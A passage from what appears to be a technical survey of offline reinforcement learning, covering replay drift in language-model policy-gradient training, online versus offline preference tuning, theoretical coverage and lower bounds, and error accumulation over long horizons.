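During online training the two models, π and π̂, are the same, so KL(π ‖ π̂) is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. During replay, any small difference between them makes the gradient non-zero, and following it increases the difference. Online, the gradient would return to zero because the next batch of answers would come from the changed model, but in replay the next batch comes from the original run, however far the replayed model has moved.

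Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same effect one token at a time. Suppose an answer already contains a fatal mistake, so its reward will be 0 whatever comes next, and the baseline is 0.5. The original model would continue with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. The replayed model has drifted to 91% and 9%. In a softmax, the expected update then changes the score behind A's probability in proportion to

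(0 − 0.5) × (0.90 − 0.91) = +0.005

and B's score by the opposite amount. Token A was already too likely and becomes more so, although neither token affects the reward. In an answer that is certain to be correct, the sign reverses and the update shrinks the difference.

Marek and Ryabinin divide the expected update at each token into "signal", the covariance between the reward and ∇log π̂, and "drift", the average reward times the average of ∇log π̂. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to better rewards. Full importance sampling removes the drift, but capping the ratios leaves some of it, which may be why the capped version eventually failed in replay.

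### When a fixed source of data is safer

Marek and Ryabinin mainly studied online training where the software that generates answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model. To create a similar mismatch, they slightly altered the weights of the model generating answers in Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. When they never updated that model, training was stable only if rewards were 1 and 0, with no negative values. This is probably because training can raise the logarithm of a probability only to zero but can lower it without limit.

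Rewards of 1 and 0 became the least stable when the generating model was repeatedly updated from the model in training. Positive rewards pull the trained model toward the model generating the data. If the generating model is fixed, the trained model has a fixed target to converge to. But if the generating model is a slightly wrong copy of the trained model, each update moves the trained model toward the copy's error, and the next copy adds the error again, so the trained model can keep drifting even when the data are fresh.

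Their correction, score centering, subtracts the average of ∇log π̂, which removes the drift without importance ratios. With a 30-billion-parameter model and answers generated at very low numerical precision, it reached 30% accuracy, compared with 12% for capped importance sampling and less than 5% for every other method. When they updated the generating model only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with importance sampling, because the signal was also out of date.

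Replay is even harder. In Sheng and colleagues' test with the smaller model, score centering reduced the drift, but the replayed model eventually fell behind the original run, even with importance sampling added. Drift therefore explains much of the collapse, but probably not all of it.

### Copying the answers instead

The saved answers contained enough information to reproduce the original model's progress. Sheng and colleagues showed this by training the initial model to make every saved answer more likely, whether correct or not, with one update per batch in the original order. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which uses no rewards. Up to a constant, its loss is KL(π ‖ π̂), the same quantity that the baseline term increases, so minimizing it moves the new model back toward the original whenever the two differ.

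On four benchmarks, the gap from the online run, averaged over training, was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. Copying wrong answers did no harm because the new model was learning how often the original gave each answer, and the original gave correct ones more often as training went on.

The order of the batches strongly affected accuracy. In reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the earliest answers. In random order, accuracy levelled off below the online run. All three models saw the same data once, so coverage can't explain the differences between them.

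Most of the history is unnecessary if only the final performance matters. Repeated training on the last batch alone brought the initial model to within one percentage point of the final online model on three benchmarks, including a set of logic puzzles on which it had been almost 72 points behind. The smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close.

These results show that the quality of the data and the stability of the update are separate issues. But they don't solve the usual offline problem, because likelihood training copies the model that generated the data, while offline reinforcement learning is supposed to improve on it. In the most similar Atari test, distillation also worked much better than learning from the recorded rewards.

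Policy-gradient replay doesn't always collapse. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image classifier, replayed MaxRL stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the online result and had better single-guess accuracy than likelihood training. The classifier makes only one decision per image, and the training used 1,024 sampled guesses for each image. Both features probably make the task easier than generating a long answer, where a small change in one token affects everything after it.

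### Why online preference tuning does better

Language-model developers also compare online and offline learning when they train models on human preferences. The data are pairs of responses, with the better one labelled. An offline method such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model directly on these pairs. An online method first trains a reward model to predict the preferences. The language model then generates new responses, and the reward model scores them.

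Unlike the Atari and robot experiments, this setting never gives the online learner a true reward, because its judge was trained on the same fixed pairs as the offline method. There is also no bootstrapping, because each response counts as a single action, and most methods penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. An advantage for online learning is therefore less obvious here than when an agent can test its actions in a real environment.

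In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a gap between the two kinds of algorithm on all four datasets they tested. They used the same loss for both and compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model. They used a larger model to simulate human judgements.

To test whether the online method did better simply because it saw more varied responses, researchers saved all of its training data, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little on three of the four datasets, but on the fourth, which contained general chat, it nearly closed the gap between the offline and online methods. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data only needed to come from roughly the current model.

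Offline training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run almost perfectly, with the training losses initially within about 0.1% of each other. Before Tang and colleagues matched the data exactly, losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helped prevent the kind of collapse that Sheng and colleagues saw.

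Better responses didn't help much either. When the final online model wrote both responses in each pair, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. In theory, the trained model should have outperformed the one that wrote the responses. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

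The offline models were also better than the online models at recognising the preferred response in a recorded pair, but worse at writing one. This resembles the regression test in Atari, where the network fitted the recorded returns well but played badly. Offline training made the preferred responses less likely, which could still satisfy the loss if the rejected ones became less likely by a greater amount.

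Some of the gap depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the model to copy only the better response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Sheng and colleagues found that shuffling hurt performance, but they trained the model to copy all responses, including the many poor ones from early in training. The disadvantage of shuffled online data also shrank with larger models on two of three datasets, while the disadvantage of ordinary offline data shrank more slowly.

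Tang and colleagues concluded that it is important for the model to learn from its own current responses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) objected that this doesn't explain where the benefit comes from, since the reward model can't add information about human preferences that wasn't in the original pairs. They proved that online and offline tuning have the same solution if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. In their summarisation experiments, the online method still performed better, even when both methods used the same optimiser and starting model.

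Swamy and colleagues explain this by arguing that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can then learn from relatively few pairs, and online training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training has to search among all possible policies. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the language model.

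They then tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it.

These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. The recorded pairs probably cover far more of what a model can write in two words than in a full summary, so better coverage could also have closed the gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help with new summaries. The objection about information doesn't show that a model's own responses are useless. Voelcker and colleagues' learned model of the environment added no new observations either, but its predictions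 stabilised the critic.

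## What the dataset must cover: proved limits and tests with good features

Some datasets don't contain enough information for any algorithm to choose good actions reliably. If two environments would produce the same data but have different best actions, any learner must choose badly in at least one of them. Most of the evidence for such limits consists of proofs, because an experiment with one algorithm can't rule out that another might have done better on the same data.

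### Two environments with identical data

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) describes a very small case. In state A, the agent can go left to state B or right to state C. Neither move gives a reward, and the agent then stays where it is forever. Suppose that in one environment B gives a reward of 1 per step and C gives none, while in the other the rewards are swapped. The dataset contains any number of moves out of A and nothing else.

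With γ = 0.9, the correct choice is worth 9 and the wrong one 0. Because the data are the same in both environments, a learner goes left with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 9(1 − p) where left is correct and 9p where left is wrong, so it loses at least 4.5 in one of the environments however much data it has.

The gap in the data is obvious here, but a learner that uses features could easily overlook it. Suppose the learner knows, correctly, that the values have this form:

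Q(A, left) = γw₁, Q(B) = w₁, Q(A, right) = γw₂, Q(C) = w₂

The data cover both weights, which would be enough in ordinary regression, where w₁ can be calculated from a measurement of γw₁. Here, the learner never observes a return. Its target for "left" is 0 + γQ(B) = γw₁, which equals its estimate whatever the value of w₁. The training loss is therefore zero from the start, and the weights keep their initial values.

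*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the data never include a state the best policy would visit, they contain no information about what to do there, and the learner can only rely on assumptions about the environment's structure.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists usually measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which Rémi Munos introduced in 2003. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple version. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a recorded transition starts with the pair (s, a), and let ν(s, a) be the probability that some policy is at that pair at some time step. The coefficient C is the smallest number for which

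ν(s, a) ≤ C μ(s, a)

holds for every pair, every policy and every time step. If a policy can reach a pair that has no chance of appearing in the data, C is infinite.

When a learner stores values in a table, C largely determines how much data it needs to evaluate a policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a single important state. Suppose a policy visits this state in 10% of episodes, but only one recorded transition in a million starts there. C is then at least 100,000. If the state's reward is +1 or −1 and all other rewards are zero, the policy is worth 0.1 or −0.1 per episode. The learner can't tell which until it sees that reward, which takes a million transitions on average.

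Careful data collection can't always keep C small. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which the agent makes a series of choices and receives a random reward at the leaf it reaches. One leaf gives a reward slightly more often than the rest. With 30 choices between two actions, the tree has more than a billion leaves, and a policy can reach any of them with certainty. C is therefore over a billion for every possible dataset. Other large environments are much easier to cover. If an agent moves between 100 cells with four actions and sees a random image generated from its current cell, some mixture of policies gives C = 400, however many different images there are.

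### When fitted Q-iteration is guaranteed to work

Good coverage doesn't help if the network can't represent the values. Let F be the set of functions the learner can represent. Realizability means that F contains the true optimal values, Q*. Bellman completeness means that for every f in F, F also contains its backup Tf, the function you get by computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with f.

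Adding functions to F cannot break realizability, but it can break completeness, because F must also contain the backup of each added function. Baird's star is both realizable and complete. The earlier two-state example is realizable but not complete, because its single weight can represent the true values but not most of the backups.

Fitted Q-iteration, which alternates between computing targets and fitting them, is the method that DQN approximates when its target network changes slowly. Chen and Jiang prove that if F is finite and complete, the greedy policy eventually comes within εV_max of the best possible return with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of transitions of order

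n = C ln(|F|/δ) / [ε²(1 − γ)⁴]

Here V_max is the largest possible return and |F| is the number of functions in F. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can apply to problems with too many states to list. Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 10,000, though this is an upper bound and a learner may need far less.

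In the proof, completeness ensures that F contains the exact average of the targets in every round, so the regression makes only sampling errors, which shrink as the dataset grows. Concentrability ensures that the mean squared error over the pairs that any policy visits is at most C times the mean squared error on the data. If the learned policy can reach an overestimated action, the overestimate therefore also contributes to the error on the data.

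Completeness is the harder condition to justify. Supervised learning needs no comparable condition. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and concentrability alone are too weak for offline learning, but they could not prove it.

### Exponential data requirements with ideal features

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assumed that the learner knows d features in which the values of every policy, not only the best one, are exactly linear. They also assumed that the data cover all d feature directions equally, which is the best coverage possible for features of bounded length. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression needs only a modest number of samples for a single decision, but evaluating a policy over H decisions can require at least on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples with any algorithm.

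Their hard problem has H levels, each with m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state on the next level and the other to the corresponding ordinary state. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The dataset contains every ordinary state, with both actions equally often, but no special state.

Each ordinary state has its own feature for the first action. The special state's feature vector is the sum of these m features divided by √m, which keeps its length at 1. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value must be √m times the first action's average value in the ordinary states.

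On the last level, ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, with a very small average r₀, and the special state has value √m r₀. On the level above, the first action leads from every ordinary state to that special state, so the action also has value √m r₀, and the special state on that level has value m r₀. Special states also give their own rewards, which make these values correct but never appear in the data. The value of the special state grows by a factor of √m with each level up, so an agent that starts in the special state on the first level has an expected return of m^(H/2) r₀.

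The return is 0 if r₀ is zero and 1 if r₀ is m^(−H/2). In the recorded data, these cases differ only by a tiny bias in the final rewards. With d = 8 and H = 20, the average final reward is either zero or about one millionth. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 4²⁰, or a trillion, samples, even though the environment has only 100 states.

With backward regression and a million samples per level, the error in the special state's value is roughly 0.002 on level 20. It doubles on each of the 19 levels above and passes 1,000 at the start, where the true value is at most 1. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is very large.

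The result also applies to choosing actions. If the agent must first choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering this environment, it can choose well only by evaluating the environment. A polynomial number of samples would suffice if the learner could observe complete returns from the current policy, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't collect those returns.

Wang, Foster and Kakade show that either of two stronger conditions, completeness or low distribution shift, makes it possible to learn from fixed data. Low distribution shift limits how much larger the features of the next state-action pairs can be than those in the data. The paper's error bound multiplies these limits across all levels, so a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 levels makes the bound about 3,300 times as large.

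### When the values can't distinguish states

The special states in that problem are missing from the data, so C is infinite and Chen and Jiang's conjecture remained open. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), using a problem in which C is at most 16.

The agent first chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of about 0.375 per step, and a gamble. There are a huge number of intermediate states, and the gamble leads only to some of them, called "planted" states. A planted state leads either to a prize state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to a state that gives no reward. No policy can reach the unplanted states, but the dataset contains them. They lead either to a state Z or to the state that gives no reward. The reward at Z makes planted and unplanted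 states equally valuable, but the dataset never includes that reward.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded moves from intermediate states to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded moves from intermediate states to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
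| Best first choice | Safe option | Gamble |

The overall frequencies are the same, so the learner can tell the environments apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. With S states, this takes at least on the order of S^(1/3) transitions, which grows without limit as S does. In data made of camera images, almost no state recurs.

The learner needs to consider only two value functions, one of which is exactly right. But this pair isn't complete, because applying a backup in environment 1 to the value function from environment 2 gives planted and unplanted states different values. A complete set would therefore need separate functions for every possible choice of planted states.

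The extra data cause the problem here. If the dataset contained only reachable states, a learner could immediately identify the better choice from the share of moves to the prize. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage.

Data from unreachable states may seem contrived, so they also proved a version in which a mixture of policies produces the data. The number of samples required then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the horizon. Jia and colleagues gave the learner complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. Evaluating another policy can still take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even though C grows only as the cube of the horizon. The difficulty again comes from states that the candidate value functions can't distinguish. The learner can do no better than treat them as one state, and C can be exponentially large in the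 merged environment.

Other assumptions can replace completeness. Foster and colleagues point out that realizability and concentrability suffice in deterministic environments, where the variance term that biases the squared one-step error disappears. In random environments, Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang's 2021 method compares candidate value functions in a tournament and assumes only realizability of the function class. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) calls this a partial positive result. The method requires stronger coverage: no action may lead to any next state with probability greater than C times that state's frequency in the data.

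### Covering only the best policy

According to Rawat, pessimistic methods, which assume that poorly covered actions are bad, need the data to cover only one policy good enough to compare against, rather than everything any policy might do. But Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this coverage is not enough for methods that approximate Q*, even with realizability and completeness.

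In their example, the agent starts by choosing one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and the other gives the same reward with a slightly higher probability, ½ + Δ. The better button leads to room B through one of many corridor states, and the other leads to room A through a different set of corridor states. The best action in either room is worth 1. In room B, the recorded action is the best one. In room A, the recorded action gives no reward, and the two unrecorded actions give rewards of 1 and −2.

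The data cover the best policy well, and the learner has only four candidate value functions. But both rooms have the same optimal value, so the learner can't tell from these functions which button leads to room B. If it guesses the button and then plays safe, it loses about half a point on average. To do better, it must either detect the difference Δ between the buttons' payouts, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or see the same corridor state in two kinds of transition, which takes about √S samples. With Δ = 0.001, the learner can lose 500 times the difference in payouts until it has about a million samples.

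Narrowing down Q* is therefore not always enough to find a safe action. Liu, Snyder and Wei show that learning becomes possible again if the best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin in every state, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. With such a penalty and completeness, the loss relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C now measures coverage of that policy only. They also give the first guarantee of this kind for function approximation with CQL, the offline method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions.

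### From worst cases to typical datasets

The lower bounds prove that hard problems exist but don show how common they are. Wang, Foster and Kakade's problem needs unrecorded states on every level that combine the features of all the recorded ones. Foster and colleagues' problem needs huge groups of states with exactly equal values but different futures. A robot or an Atari game may have neither property. Many simulated tasks are also nearly deterministic, which removes the second obstacle if coverage is good.

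The positive guarantees don't describe typical datasets well either. If the dataset lacks even one state-action pair that some policy can reach, C is infinite, even if no sensible policy would reach that pair. The DQN Replay Dataset must lack many such pairs, yet offline agents trained on it did well. So concentrability and completeness are sufficient for learning but often unnecessary, and neither is easy to check from a dataset.

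The theorems show that a large dataset and a network able to represent the right answer are not always enough, though supervised learning might suggest they are. If an offline method works, it must be benefiting from some further property of the environment, the data or the network. Experiments are needed to find out whether features from real networks have such a property.

### Pre-trained features and mixed data

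In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) gave the learner features that should have been nearly ideal. They first trained agents online, using DQN on two small control problems and TD3 on four simulated robots. Each agent's final policy became the target policy, and the last hidden layer of its value network supplied the features. A linear function of those features could therefore approximate the target policy's values.

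The offline learner only had to find the linear weights. The target policy never changed, so the learner could not select overestimated actions. Each dataset combined a million transitions from the target policy with either 0.5, 1 or 2 million from random behaviour or a million from one of four weaker policies. The researchers repeated the whole process five times and measured the root mean squared error of the estimated values in 100 states. They also chose the ridge penalty strength that gave the lowest error, which a real offline learner couldn't do.

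One method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), solves directly for the TD fixed point. Its error rose steadily as the researchers added random data.

| Data | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random transitions | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The average values were 321 on Hopper and 337 on Walker2d, so the largest errors were about 5% and 20% of those averages. The Hopper estimate might still be useful.

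Fitted Q-iteration did much worse. With data from the weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and policy, including all four on the Ant robot. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker policy, so the estimate was too inaccurate to compare them reliably. HalfCheetah was the exception, with errors of 36 to 86 and differences of 118 to 483. This test is hard to pass when two policies are almost equally good, as on Hopper, where two of the supposedly weaker policies were slightly better than the target.

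Weaker added policies didn't always cause larger errors. On Walker2d, the errors for the four added policies, ordered from strongest to weakest, were 121, over 1,000, 43 and over 1,000. In some cases the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. Adding random data also generally increased the error of fitted Q-iteration, with both pre-trained and random features.

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues derived the growth from the update itself. Apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty, each round multiplies the error in the weights by γL, where

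L = (ΦᵀΦ/N + λI)⁻¹ ΦᵀΦ′/N

Φ holds the features of the N recorded pairs, Φ′ holds those of the next pairs under the target policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty. They prove that the error stays bounded under the low-shift condition from linear TD learning, provided the data also cover the starting states. At γ = 0.99, that condition requires the mean square of the next pairs' features to be at most about 2% larger than that of the recorded pairs in any direction.

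A simulation confirmed that the error can grow without noise. It used 100 transitions with 100 random features, deterministic rewards and next states, and values that were exactly linear in the features. The data covered every feature direction, yet the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds. With 200 transitions, it grew more slowly but still exponentially.

Missing information can't explain the failures on the six tasks. At least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, and a learner that discarded the rest would have returned to the low error of the first condition. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling with the correct weights would therefore have worked. The added transitions were accurate, but they changed the relative weights the regression gave its errors, as in the two-state example.

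They conclude that offline learning is stable only under "extremely mild distribution shift". This conclusion fits fitted Q-iteration better than LSTD, and it applies to features that stay fixed during offline training. They mention successes in realistic applications and don't conclude that offline learning is impossible. They warn that many benchmark datasets were collected while training an online agent, so a large share of the data is close to the target policy. An algorithm can do well on such a benchmark without tolerating much shift.

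## Error accumulation over long horizons with very large datasets

On some long tasks, offline agents stop improving with more data while they still fail most of the time, even when the dataset is a thousand times the usual size and covers the task well. One explanation is that small errors in the targets add up over the hundreds or thousands of steps between an early decision and its reward.

### A billion transitions

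*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more data alone can improve offline methods, using between a million and a billion generated transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm must solve the puzzle Lights Out, on a panel of 20 buttons in one and 24 in the other. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. Each task had five test goals.

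The experiments used four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns values using only recorded actions. SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal, without bootstrapping.

None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and all of them scored zero on the cubes at every dataset size. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. The 16% is an average over five goals. SAC+BC reached one of them in 79% of attempts and never reached the other four.

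Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters (35 times the usual size), improved SAC+BC on some tasks but sometimes made results worse, and they still scored close to zero on the cubes. In all, Park and colleagues tried nine changes to SAC+BC, including transformers, more expressive policies, ten critics instead of two, lower learning rates and slower target networks. Weight decay, larger batches and five times as much training each helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks. They also tried Baird's residual-gradient method, which didn't help.

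### Keeping distribution shift out of the test

Park and colleagues tried to remove every difficulty except task length. They gave the agents the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. Scripts collected the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places, independently of the test goals. The researchers also left out some test goals that might have required the agents to handle unfamiliar situations.

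To check that the scripts' data were good enough, they trained the same methods on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons. The methods generally improved on these versions when given more data. But the easier versions also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999, so task length wasn't the only difference.

The evidence that coverage wasn't the problem is stronger for the 20-button puzzle, which another method solved 96% of the time with the same data, than for the cubes, where the best score was 36%. Eight cubes can be arranged in far more ways than two cubes can, and even a billion transitions may miss important arrangements. The data also remained off-policy. A script that presses random buttons visits states in different proportions from an agent solving the puzzle, and linear theory shows that this mismatch alone can cause trouble.

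### The combination lock

Park and colleagues removed most of these doubts with a smaller experiment. They built a "combination lock" with H states in a line, where H ranged from 256 to 4,096. In each state, one of two actions is correct and moves the agent forward, while the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the end. The states are labelled in random order, so the network has to memorise the correct action for each one.

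The researchers compared DQN using ordinary one-step targets with DQN using 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate. Each version trained for five million updates on data that suited its targets. One-step DQN received every state-action pair equally often, while 64-step DQN received sequences of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions, starting from every state equally often. No action was missing from the data, and both versions had the same correct values to learn.

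The experiment measured the TD error, which is the difference between a value estimate and its training target, and the Q error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value. The true value is known here because it depends only on the number of steps left.

As the lock grew longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than 64-step DQN's. The two had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN's Q errors were much larger and increased with distance from the end of the lock. Both networks were therefore fitting their targets about equally well, but the one-step targets were wrong. Changing the network size, learning rate or target-network speed helped little.

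Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain this with a short derivation. For a fixed policy on a deterministic chain without discounting, let

e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

be the amount by which the estimate at step t fails to match the next one. The true values match exactly, so e_t is also the difference between the total errors at steps t and t+1. If the value at the end is known, the total error at step t is

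e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

This equation gives the actual size of the total error, while earlier bounds in this literature show only how large it could become. Suppose each mismatch is about 0.1, which would look like a small training error. Over 4,096 steps, independent mismatches add up to a typical error of 6.4, because they partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If all the mismatches have the same sign, the total is about 410. With 64-step targets, there are only 64 mismatches to add, so mismatches of the same size total about 0.8 if they are independent and 6.4 if they all have the same sign.

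Such errors matter because the two actions at the start of the lock have almost the same value. With 4,096 states, the correct action is worth −4,096 and the wrong one −4,097. An error that shifts both values equally doesn't change which action looks better, but the wrong action looks better if errors raise its value by more than 1 relative to the correct one.

Discounting limits how much error accumulates. If the mismatches are independent, their combined effect is at most about 22 times that of a single one at γ = 0.999, or 7 times at γ = 0.99. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004% of its value, so the agent can hardly detect it.

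### Slow learning or accumulated error?

Xu and colleagues repeated the one-step test and found that the error grew roughly a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. For mismatches of constant size, their equation predicts that making the chain eight times longer increases the error only about threefold if the mismatches are independent, or eightfold if they all have the same sign.

Unfinished training may have caused part of the increase. Their target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the main network at each update, so it lagged by about 200 updates. At that rate, information would need roughly 800,000 updates to travel back through 4,096 states, and training lasted only a million updates. Estimates that are still changing slowly can also have a small TD error but a large Q error. Park and colleagues trained for five times as long, so slow learning is a less likely explanation of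 their result.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also finds that errors depend on the order of training as well as the length of the chain. It measures errors in a small environment where the true distances between states are known. When the model trains on examples in no particular order, long-range targets increasingly depend on shorter-range estimates that haven't settled yet. Training the shorter-range estimates first reduces this problem.

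### Ways to shorten the chain

Multi-step targets shorten the chain of bootstrapped updates most directly, and they also made soft divergence less common in online DQN. If all the recorded actions within those steps are good, following them does not make the target worse.

Action chunking treats a short sequence of actions as one decision. The critic estimates the value of the whole sequence, and the agent then executes it without replanning. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that chunks of h actions reduce the factor by which errors can accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.999, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 40 with chunks of 25 actions.

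Hierarchical methods use a high-level policy to choose a subgoal a few dozen steps away and a low-level policy to choose the actions to reach it. This can help even if the values are perfect, because the right step toward a nearby point in a maze is much easier to learn than the right first step toward a distant one, which depends on the layout of the whole maze.

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of backups and the policy's task. One policy learns to propose subgoals by imitating the recorded trajectories, using the states they reached 25 or 50 steps later. A critic scores 32 proposals and picks the best, and a second imitation policy supplies the actions. The critic trains on multi-step SARSA targets, which use only recorded behaviour. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses a critic to choose among proposed actions.

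The table gives average success rates with 100 million transitions.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | 0% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| CRL | 0% | 15% | 2% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Hierarchical behavioural cloning | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
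| SHARSA | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of SAC+BC, which use the same networks and differ mainly in the length of their targets. Longer targets raised success from 19% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. This supports the view that one-step backups were the obstacle in those two tasks.

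The cube results need a different explanation. Multi-step targets scored zero with every amount of data, while hierarchical imitation, which learns no values, reached 26%, so learning the policy must have been at least part of the difficulty. CRL, which doesn't bootstrap, did well in the maze but no better than the bootstrapping methods on the puzzles.

Shortening the chain didn't always help. With only a million transitions, ordinary SAC+BC scored 17% on the smaller puzzle and 9% on the larger one, while the multi-step version scored 0% on both. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million transitions to a billion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce the accumulation of errors without removing its cause.

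### What a longer backup costs

A multi-step target values an action as if the agent will follow the recorded actions for the next several steps. If some of those later actions are bad, the target undervalues the first one. More data from the same source doesn't correct this bias.

Xu and colleagues combine both effects in an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task with H steps and n-step targets:

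error² ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²A²

L is the mean squared training error, and A is the average amount by which a recorded action is worse than the target policy's choice. The first term is the accumulated mismatch, which shrinks as n grows, and the second is the bias from bad actions, which increases.

For a task of 4,096 steps with L = 0.01, one-step targets give an error of 6.4. Using 64-step targets reduces the error to about 4.1 if the average recorded action is 0.001 worse than the best one, but increases it to about 40 if the average action is 0.01 worse. The better choice depends on how good the recorded behaviour is over short stretches. Park and colleagues' scripts moved competently from one random subtask to the next, which suits multi-step targets well.

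To test this on the lock, Xu and colleagues replaced some of the recorded actions with wrong ones. 64-step learning diverged even when 88% of the sequences contained no mistake. Mistakes on the lock have severe consequences, since a wrong action near the end sets the agent back thousands of steps. The wrong actions didn't affect one-step learning, because it doesn't depend on the agent repeating them.

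*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) makes a related objection to any fixed backup length. A long backup can stabilise learning on long tasks, but it hides differences between individual actions and can leave the agent with a poor policy.

Action chunking avoids the bias because the later actions are part of the decision being valued. But for a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, a chunk of eight actions has 168 dimensions. A few sampled chunks cover very little of that space, and the agent can't correct a mistake until the chunk ends. In Xu and colleagues' tests, chunking solved a two-cube task after further online training but scored zero on both humanoid mazes.

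### Using recorded sequences selectively

In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) keep the one-step target and use longer sequences only as a check on it. The check relies on the fact that following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally can't be better, on average, than acting optimally from the start. Their method, LQL, raises an estimate that is lower than a recorded sequence implies, and lowers a later estimate that is so high that delaying good behaviour would seem better than starting with it. A bad recorded action therefore doesn't automatically lower the value of the action before it. In random environments, though, a lucky sequence can make a poor action look good.

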